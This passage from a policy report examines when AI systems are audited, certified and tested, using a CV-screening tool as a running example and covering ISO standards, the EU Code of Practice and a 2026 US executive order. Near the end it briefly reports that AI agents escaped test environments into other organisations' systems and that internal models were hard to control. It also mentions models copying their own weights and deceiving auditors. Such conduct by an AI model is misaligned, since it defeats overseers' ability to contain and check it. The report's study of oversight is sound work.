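The certifier hears about some changes between visits. The rules in Standards Malaysia's edition require the certifier's contract to make the client report without delay anything that may affect the management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. The examples include changes of ownership, key technical staff and sites, and major changes to processes, but not a new language model. A supplier that replaced the model under its usual procedure would have no obvious reason to report it.

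If the supplier abolished the second engineer's approval to release faster, it would probably have to report the change, even if the tool itself stayed the same. The certifier could then audit the supplier at short notice, as it can after a complaint. A certificate tied to one version of the tool would depend on the tool instead of the supplier's process, and could lapse with each new model.

### Beginning, repeating and closing an impact assessment

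Impact assessments under ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, are tied more closely to the stages of a system's life. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, places them at design, at deployment and whenever something significant changes. Such changes include those in the system's intended use, users or operating environment, in customers' expectations, and in relevant laws and policies. ISO (2025) also recommends assessment during post-market monitoring.

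This list is broader than the trigger in Canada's directive, which depends on changes to the system's functionality or scope. A new discrimination law could reopen the assessment of the CV tool even if neither the supplier nor the council had changed the software. CMS also mentions changes in data, so monthly retraining might reopen it too if the supplier judged the change significant.

An organisation closes an assessment by approving it, and should specify in advance who signs it off and when it needs external validation. The closure is provisional because monitoring and periodic review follow, and the organisation maintains the documentation throughout the system's life. CMS advises organisations to set regular review dates and link them to business or regulatory milestones. Organisations can also use a short screening exercise to decide which systems need a full assessment.

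CMS describes several of these steps as requirements, but ISO (2025) presents ISO/IEC 42005 as guidance. This guidance probably matters most to organisations that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because that standard also highlights the need to consider effects on individuals and society. An annex to ISO/IEC 42005 shows how the two standards fit together. If the supplier had last reviewed its assessment 20 releases ago, an auditor would have good reason to ask why.

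### The order of engineering work

ISO/IEC 5338, the lifecycle standard from ISO (2023), describes 33 processes for building, buying and running AI systems. It prescribes no fixed lifecycle, and teams may repeat stages or work on several at once, but some stages still depend on earlier ones. For a machine-learning model, a team sets requirements, acquires and prepares data, trains the model, then tests it before deployment and again afterwards. Teams may turn the boundaries between stages into gates by setting entry and exit criteria, which depend on the system.

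ISO/IEC 5338's most useful contribution to timing is "continuous validation", its term for testing after deployment. The example lifecycle in an older standard, ISO/IEC 22989, included this stage only for systems that keep learning in use. ISO/IEC 5338 extends the stage to other systems because a model can become less suitable even if nobody alters it. For example, applicants may start writing their CVs with AI, which changes the data the tool receives (data drift). The council may also revise its view of what makes a good candidate, which changes the output it wants (concept drift).

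However, for models that experts build from explicit knowledge or rules, the standard's list of key steps ends at deployment. A simple filter that rejects applicants without a certain qualification would be one such model, and it too can become outdated if the council changes its entry requirements.

Suppliers should also consider how to agree with buyers on monitoring the system in operation and correcting poor performance. The council would do well to negotiate these terms before it signs. A team that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 5338 must carry out all the standard's processes or document why any it omits aren't relevant. It can leave out continuous validation only if it gives a written reason, which the council can ask to see.

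### Accreditation and the European standards

A buyer that relies on a certificate also needs to know who checked the certifier. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, was still completing the accreditation of its first seven certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, including BSI and LRQA. Another 12 organisations were applying. UKAS was observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

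A certifier that issued a certificate in early 2025 therefore can't have had UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 at the time. It may still have been competent, and another country's accreditor may have approved it. The council should ask who accredited the certifier for this standard, and when.

The International Accreditation Forum, the global association of accreditation bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Its archived site, IAF (2024), refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated for current information.

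Product certification is developing separately. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17067, ISO's guidelines on certification schemes for products in general, is at the final-draft stage. Certifiers can include an audit under ISO/IEC 42006 in a scheme for AI products, so a future scheme could combine an audit of the supplier with tests of the CV tool.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards to support the AI Act. The standards were late, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties. A harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself do so, and under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. If the council were in the EU, a supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still have to complete the AI Act's conformity assessment before selling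 the council the tool in 2028.

### What a buyer can take from a certificate

Certifying every release is hardly practical for a product that changes each month. If approval took six months, the lower figure in the survey of IT security products that DSIT cited, the supplier would have released six newer versions before the first certificate arrived. An audit of the management system examines what stays the same between releases, such as who may approve a change and what happens when a test fails. Auditors who sample three releases at each of the three audits see only nine of 36, but working controls also apply to the other 27. A supplier's own bias results also deserve more trust if an outsider has examined how it produces them.

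Buyers may mistake the supplier's management system certificate for approval of the tool. To prevent this, the rules reproduced by Standards Malaysia bar a client from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that suggests the product conforms. A badge on the CV tool's login page would probably break that rule. A brochure could say that the supplier has a certified AI management system, but a busy council officer could easily read "certified AI management" as "certified AI".

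Certifiers must enforce these rules, and they check the use of their marks during surveillance audits. They also depend on their clients' fees, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality. Scope also causes confusion. A certificate that covers only the supplier's payroll software provides no evidence about how the recruitment team works. The certificate must state its scope, so the council can check it before signing a contract.

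The council should also ask for the release record of the version it is about to use, including the bias results and the name of the person who approved them. A supplier that follows its own release procedure should be able to produce that record within a day or two.

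## Arguments for early, late and continuous assessment

Laws, guidance and standards place assessments anywhere from a system's first sketch to annual visits years after its release. Arguments about when to assess start from two facts: the supplier of the CV tool can change its design most cheaply before building it, and nobody can test the tool on the council's applicants until it exists.

### What an early assessment can change

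Outside auditors have tended to examine AI systems after release, when the systems had already harmed some users. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed that developers set up a dedicated team of employees to audit each product before launch. An audit at that point can still lead a company to abandon the product, which is much harder once customers depend on it.

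The proposal has five stages, each with its own documents:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the purpose and likely effects, with minimal use of the system | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist and have missing ones written | Checklist; descriptions of the model and its training data |
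| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan remedies | Remediation plan; design history; audit report |

The order matters because testers use the list of failures to decide what to look for. For the CV tool, interviews might reveal that the engineers had defined a good applicant as someone managers had hired in the past. The testers would then know to compare applicants with and without career breaks.

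Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when customers smile. According to the records, 78% of the people in the training data are 45 or younger, and the system works less well in tests for under-represented groups, so the developers might add more varied data and leave the smile trigger off by default. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Here the audit might stall or end the project. Because both clients are fictional, the examples explain the method but are not evidence that it prevents harm.

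Developers of machine learning systems have a further reason to start assessment early. A model mixes its data sources, so engineers can rarely improve one part of its behaviour without affecting the rest. If the supplier retrains the tool to stop it marking down applicants for career breaks, other applicants' scores may change too, and the supplier has to repeat tests the tool already passed.

An early audit also needs people with inside access to the company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside examination of the social network, relied on part of the code and recorded questions it could not resolve but an internal auditor could have put to an engineer. The external audits of planning and proof of concept that Ema and colleagues favour would need the same access.

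### What only a late assessment can find

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. The data change, people adapt to the system, and customers find uses that the developer never planned. Applicants to the council may learn which phrases raise their scores, and recruiters may stop reading applications below the cut-off. If the supplier then retrains the tool on the council's hires, the tool's earlier rejections will affect what it learns.

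Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an extreme case, learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that Tay was producing racist and anti-Semitic posts within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Reviewers of the design could have identified the danger of letting it learn from strangers, but they could hardly have predicted what those strangers would teach it.

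Live use is also harder to prepare for than a known test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road. A supplier that knows which sample CVs the assessor will use can tune its tool to them, even without intending to cheat.

By the time a late assessment finds a problem, people may already have suffered harm. Verma and colleagues warn that external audits after deployment can delay remedies and let harmful effects spread. The remedies are also more limited, because the developer has to correct a running system quickly and usually has no time to retrain it fully. If an auditor found after six months that the CV tool underrated people with career breaks, the supplier could adjust the scores within days, but the jobs those people had applied for would already be filled.

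Even a late audit needs criteria chosen early. American courts used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at about twice the rate of white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides could make their case from the same data because nobody had settled which kind of fairness the tool had to achieve.

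### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described this tension in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but once they can see the harm, controlling it is expensive and takes a long time. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reports that his example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. Change had become difficult by the time these problems were obvious, decades later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the difficulty partly to people and institutions that have adjusted to a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

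The dilemma applies less well to a single product than to a whole technology. Croy points out that forecasters could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than anyone could about the car in 1908. Assessors can likewise examine the CV tool usefully at an early stage, because they already know that a model trained on biased hiring decisions may repeat the bias. A new general-purpose language model is closer to Collingridge's original case, because its developer can't list everything people will do with it.

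Once the council has moved the staff who used to read CVs to other work, it can't switch the tool off without finding people to read the CVs. This makes the tool harder to control than it may seem, even though a supplier can alter software overnight.

Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma and rarely engage with the remedies. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and cost little to undo. Where the cost of correction is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become established.

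For the council, this could mean signing a one-year contract instead of a five-year one, keeping a few experienced readers, storing rejected applications so that staff can reconsider them, and requiring the supplier to keep the previous version available. These precautions would help with many kinds of fault, including ones nobody has thought of.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. This is a serious objection to a rule for all technologies, but it is weaker here because the council can get a price for a shorter contract and knows roughly what it would cost to rehire a reader. Croy is still right that the choice involves prediction, and an early assessment can help the council decide what to monitor and how much to spend on keeping the decision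 reversible, even if it can't establish that the tool will be fair.

### When auditors judge their own advice

Bringing an auditor in early threatens the auditor's independence. Suppose that in 2027 an auditor advises the supplier to delete employment dates from the training data, to stop the model learning to penalise career breaks. In 2028 the supplier asks the same auditor whether the finished tool treats women returning from maternity leave fairly. If the model has inferred the breaks from other details, such as the year of a qualification, the auditor has to report that its own advice failed. Even an honest auditor might look less hard for that fault than for one somebody else had caused.

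The five-stage method carries this risk because auditors and engineers write the remediation plan together. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and regard internal audit as only one part of a wider system of checks. The same problem can arise when engineers move into the audit team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn that these engineers may examine controls they recently helped to design, and suggest cooling-off periods, which banks already use.

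Outside auditors, like certifiers, usually depend on fees from the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping auditing separate from consulting, barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and setting fees that don't depend on the result. An auditor with a fixed fee may still hope for next year's contract, so the paper also calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid this dependence. Other professions treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist AI auditor may find it hard to stay below such a limit because so few companies develop the most advanced models.

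Verma and colleagues favour rotating external auditors. Rotation limits familiarity, but each new firm needs time to learn how the system works and may miss a gradual decline that its predecessor would have noticed.

A less expensive safeguard is to let the early auditor report problems without proposing solutions, as the rules for certifying management systems already require. The auditor could tell the supplier that its training data contain too few people with career breaks, and leave the engineers to decide what to do. Alternatively, an employee from outside the product team could do the early audit and pass the records to an independent firm for the later audit. Raji and colleagues intended their documents to be useful to third parties in this way. The independent firm would still need to check the records, because the supplier's own staff would have written them.

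### Assurance levels and certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed recent proposal on timing. It covers "frontier" companies, whose models are at most about a year behind the state of the art. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. Their main idea is to examine each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Automated tools would monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the system's settings and its responses to users.

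Settings matter because a system can change while its model stays the same. The supplier of the CV tool could rewrite the hidden instructions to the language model, or relax a filter, without changing the model's version number. An auditor who recorded only that number would not know that the tool now worked differently.

The proposal also defines four levels of assurance, according to how long auditors spend and how much they can see:

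| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to the system; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and actual practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's internals; sample logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
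| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable immediately, and thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They describe the costs as loose estimates. The durations are proposals, and outside testers may actually get less time before a release.

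The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves when the audit ends. They are a poor guide to how long that conclusion will hold, except where auditors keep monitoring. For example, a company could spend three months on a level 2 audit and replace the model a week later.

Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. A material change in any of these would flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) take a similar position for the US Department of Defense in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. In their three-phase process, a team prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it. The declaration that a system is assured depends on that maintenance, which includes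 revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

It is hard to define which changes are "material". Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter. If any change cancelled the certificate, a supplier might delay fixing a fault to keep its certificate. Cancelling it only for important changes would require someone to measure the effects of each change first, as under the American rules for federal agencies.

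Flagging a certificate avoids part of this problem. The supplier could report every change automatically, and the certificate would show "under review" until an auditor had decided whether the change mattered. The council would then know that the tool had changed since the audit, and could ask staff to read more of the CVs in the meantime. But buyers might start to ignore the warning if it appeared after every trivial update.

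### A simple model of audit intervals

A little arithmetic gives a sense of how quickly audits can go out of date. Suppose that changes serious enough to invalidate an audit arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, and that auditors return every T years. The chance that no such change has occurred by time t after an audit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval between two audits gives the expected share of time for which the latest audit still describes the system:

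share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The rates below are invented for illustration, and measured rates of change would have to replace them in any real plan.

| Invalidating changes per year | Annual audits | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 52% | 79% |
| 12 | 8% | 17% | 32% | 63% |

If a system changes six times a year, an annual audit describes the current version for an average of two months in twelve. More frequent audits increase that share of the year, but each additional audit adds less than the one before. Moving from annual to quarterly audits takes three more audits a year and adds 35 percentage points, while moving from quarterly to monthly takes another eight and adds 27.

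The model assumes that changes are independent, that their average rate is constant, and that each one permanently invalidates the whole audit. This is often too pessimistic, because a change that makes a security test obsolete may leave a finding about bias intact. The model also assumes that auditors make no mistakes and report instantly, which is too optimistic. With six changes a year and a month between the tests and the report, the chance that the report is still accurate when it arrives is 61%.

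Suppliers also tend to release new versions on planned dates. Suppose the supplier makes a change that invalidates earlier audits on the first day of every second month. An annual audit would stay valid for two months if done just after one of these releases, but for only one day if done the day before. Monthly audits would describe the current tool all the time if done just after the first of the month, but only about half the time if done just before. Picking a better date costs nothing, so the council should ask for the release calendar before it agrees on a timetable. It should also consider when people apply, because an audit that is valid for two quiet months protects few applicants.

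Monitoring can show when an audit finding has expired, so audits can be done when needed, although it doesn't make the finding last longer. Suppose that a monitor notices every invalidating change at once, and that an auditor finishes examining the current version two weeks later. With six such changes a year, about five audits a year would keep the latest audit accurate 81% of the time. Twelve audits a year on fixed dates would do slightly worse.

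The result depends heavily on how many changes the monitor detects. If it missed half of them and there were no scheduled audits, the share would fall to 45%, because an outdated audit would stay in place until the monitor detected a later change. A supplier that relies on monitoring therefore still needs occasional scheduled audits.

### What continuous auditing costs

Few organisations could carry out full audits as often as the faster schedules in the model require. Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, since a formal audit often takes several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. A rapid review after an unexpected event takes six to eight weeks and provides only limited assurance. If re-examination in the model took seven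 weeks instead of two, the share would drop from 81% to 55%.

Cost also limits how often the largest developers can be audited. Twelve level 1 audits a year would cost $3.6 million at the lowest estimate, about as much as continuous oversight at a higher level. The supplier of a CV tool could afford monthly checks only if they were far narrower, such as one bias test on a fixed set of applications.

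The burden on staff may be harder to reduce than the expense. Auditors need interviews, documents and demonstrations, and they check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. The engineers and safety staff who help them are often the people who would otherwise be fixing those problems. Gomez and colleagues call the effect of auditing too often "assurance fatigue". They would reserve quarterly audits for the highest risks and the period after a serious incident. They base this advice on professional standards and earlier research, and don't measure how many hours an AI company's staff spend on an audit.

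Continuous auditing in the strict sense means software checks controls and risks all the time. This can reduce the burden, because the software collects logs and reports without anyone requesting them. But the company has to build and maintain the software, and internal audit teams often lack the necessary skills. The software also gathers large amounts of sensitive data, which in the council's case would include thousands of job applications. Gomez and colleagues add that the audit tools need oversight too, which could lead to an endless series of checks on checks. The supplier could limit this by occasionally planting a known fault and seeing whether the software reports it.

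Frequent measurement can also produce false alarms, because each measurement covers fewer cases. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditing a live system is a statistical problem. Suppose the council receives 80 applications a week, from 48 men and 32 women, and the tool treats both groups equally. Software calculates the women's impact ratio every week and raises an alarm if it falls below 0.8. By chance alone, that would happen in about one week in eight, or six or seven times a year. Staff who investigated each alarm and found nothing wrong would probably take the next one less seriously. Using three months of applications in each calculation would almost eliminate false alarms, but a real fault could go unnoticed for most of that time.

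A log of every change to the model and its settings avoids this weakness because it records what the supplier did and involves no sampling. The supplier can also rerun stored applications before each release, as suggested for New York. Both checks are easy to automate and need little staff time. The council could then calculate the impact ratio from live applications once a quarter, when it has enough of them for the figure to be meaningful.

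## Testing general-purpose models before and after release

The council's supplier can log its own changes, but the company that develops the language model makes some of the most important ones. Developers of such general-purpose models also test them, mostly for dangers that have little to do with hiring, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Most rules for these tests follow product law in making the moment the model goes on sale the main checkpoint.

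### Why release is a weak gate

Release comes fairly late in a model's life. Suppose a developer starts pretraining, the large first stage of training, in September 2027 and releases the model on 31 January 2028. Before release, once the model works, engineers refine it and may also use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. A check at release cannot prevent an accident during this work, or the theft of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) in December. If the developer keeps the model for itself, the check never applies.

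A model's abilities can also change after release. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power on each answer, and the tests done in January may then understate what it can do. Other companies build the model into products, such as the CV tool, that the developer never examines.

### Dates in the European Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is meant to spread testing across this whole period. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also look for other dangers, which may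 include discrimination. But the council would learn almost nothing about how the model ranks applicants from a good report on all four.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike the high-risk sequence for the CV tool, these duties already have practical effect.

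For the model in the example, the Code would produce roughly this calendar, ignoring public holidays:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| From September 2027 | Light tests at points the developer has chosen |
| 3 January 2028 | Latest start for full evaluations lasting 20 business days |
| 17 January | Latest date to confirm the company's safety framework; the EU's AI Office gets access within five business days |
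| 31 January | Full risk assessment complete; report due at the AI Office; release |
| 21 February | Latest date for the full report, if the developer used an interim one |
| 31 July | Updated report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable |
| 31 January 2029 | Review of the framework, unless problems require one sooner |

The company-wide framework defines risk tiers, lists the safeguards each tier needs and forecasts when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The developer must confirm it at least two weeks before release and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model falls under the rules. For a company's first such model, the two-week deadline alone could allow evaluations to begin before anyone has approved the criteria for judging them, but the four-week deadline will often prevent this because it can fall much earlier.

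The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse evaluations for most systemic risks. This doesn't include time to fix anything. If the evaluators in the example finish on Friday 28 January, the developer has a weekend to respond before a Monday release. Under the Code, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the release, and then assess the risks again.

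The developer makes that decision itself. The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but can leave out the detailed evaluation results. People could therefore use the model for three weeks before the office sees those results.

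### Light tests that decide when to run full ones

The Code of Practice asks for "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, while a model is being developed. The developer chooses the points in development at which to run them and has to justify its choice. These points may depend on time, on the amount of computing power used in training, or on who can use the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example testing schedule for an imaginary company. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it as sample text for developers and doesn't present it as an ideal policy. The company runs light tests each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) doubles and after each later phase of training. It also tests before giving new teams access to the model, giving the model new tools, or using it for significant internal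 operations.

Testing a model each time the computing power used to train it doubles leaves long gaps near the end of training. If a run lasts 16 weeks, uses computing power at a steady rate and has its first test after one week, the next tests come after weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the final gap takes up half the run. A company worried about sudden gains could add tests at fixed intervals, which would take little extra work if they were automatic.

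A developer may have to test a model to find out whether a full assessment is due. Light tests partly solve this problem because the developer runs them anyway, and a surprising result can lead to a full assessment. But light tests need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, which include serious efforts to draw out everything the model can do. A quick benchmark may miss an ability that appears only when the model has better tools, and then nothing would prompt the developer to run a full assessment.

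After release, the developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds could include further training, new tools, an incident or a better testing method. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions that would undermine the case, much as the certificates that Brundage and colleagues propose would.

If a developer deliberately updates a model and the change is large enough to require a new report, the developer must finish the assessment before putting the changed model on the market. For a new version due on 1 March 2029, 20 business days of evaluation would take up all of February. The developer decides whether the change is large enough, and can reuse earlier findings that are still appropriate.

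The six-monthly update covers only the developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip it if the model hasn't changed, or if a more capable one is due within a month. Once the newer model is released, the old one can fall outside the six-monthly schedule while the CV tool still runs on it. The council would then depend on the other triggers and its own supplier.

### Outside evaluators

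The Code goes further on outside review than most of the national guidance. Before release, developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own teams, and give them adequate time and access. This access can include versions of the model with few or no safeguards, which show what it could do if someone disabled the protections. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially.

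A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases: when a new model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or when it is at least as safe as an earlier model that went on sale before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. This seems sensible for a small, cheap model, although the decision again depends partly on quick tests.

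The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The search must have started early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. For a release on 31 January after four weeks of evaluation, that call would have to open by 6 December. If nobody suitable responds, the developer can still release the model, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

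After release, the Code gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning records where available, and a matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Before release, the Code doesn't expressly require evaluators to test the exact version that will go on sale, so a developer could give them a copy and keep training the model for several more weeks.

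### Thirty days for the US government

The American arrangement is shorter and leaves much more open. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

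Thirty days is a maximum, so a three-day review would also satisfy the order. The period ends when selected partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order lets the government help choose these partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences first. It doesn't specify which version the government should see, or require another review after an update.

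BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Fourteen days include only ten business days, while 30 days include about 20. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may still be too short to identify some risks and that developers may decline to take part.

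The government finished the framework in August but hasn't published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal followed a September agreement with the group. Suppliers and customers therefore can't check whether the framework resolves the questions that the order leaves open.

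### Whether the framework is a licence

By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

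In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. He says that no single step creates a licence, but that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers could hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare, asks which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether developers can still share models with foreign governments.

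There is also a case against calling it a licence. Export controls have their own purpose, and the America First Policy Institute, which supports them, reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China and Russia might use the models. The order also does not require developers to submit models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, makes the opposite complaint to Conner's, that the order creates a workable structure but does not make it mandatory.

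Conner's description is more accurate for GPT-5.6. The access period in the order ends when partners receive a model, but OpenAI then waited 12 more days for clearance to release it to everyone. The order doesn't mention this additional step. This case doesn't show that every later release has needed permission, because the framework wasn't finished until August and its terms are secret.

Critics who disagree about regulation agree more about how it should be carried out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a compulsory approval system in practice, while Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary, but notes that the company itself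 wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle. A columnist at Semafor suspects that the government doesn't yet have much of a method, rather than that it is hiding one.

A published rule would resolve many of these objections, even if it were stricter. A developer that knows a review takes 30 days can start it 30 days earlier, but it can't plan around a request that arrives shortly before launch or has no stated end.

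### What the public record shows

Readers would need to know who tested each model, for how long, whether the testers saw the final version and whether they continued after release to compare how thoroughly different models were tested. Developers' own reports on new models, often called system cards, are the natural place for this information. Little of it is public for the American government's role in the June 2026 releases.

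| Arrangement or release | Who examines the model | Time | Final version? | After release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer and independent evaluators | 20 business days for most risks | Not expressly required | Yes |
| Earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | US government | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Not specified | Not specified |
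| Fable 5 | Commerce Department reviewed safeguards | 18 days from the controls to their removal | The public version | Review began after release |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department reviewed safeguards | 14 days until partners regained access | Not stated | Review began after release |
| GPT-5.6 | US government saw the plans and capabilities | 12 days from limited preview to clearance | Not stated | Not stated |

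The last three periods measure how long the government restricted access and are weak evidence of how much testing anyone did. The America First Policy Institute reports that Commerce eased the controls after "progress" on safeguards, which could mean anything from new tests to a promise. Tech Policy Press counts 19 days for the whole shutdown of Anthropic's models, one more than the table gives for Fable, probably because access returned the day after Commerce lifted the controls.

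The Congressional Research Service notes that the NIST agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after launch, but didn't cover every leading developer or provide for public information about the tests. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the government body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing reports on their capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Buyers such as the supplier of the CV tool have therefore lost one independent source for checking a developer's own account.

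### Events before release

Several events in late 2026 drew attention to how models behave before they are sold. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

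The Code already has a deadline that suits such cases. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and this duty applies throughout the model's life, including before release. The definition of a breach expressly includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of secure storage. The timetable for high-risk systems has no such separate deadline.

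On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at the same two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and these internal models had proved hard to control in tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If companies did keep such models internal, a rule tied to release would no longer cover the models that worried their employees most.

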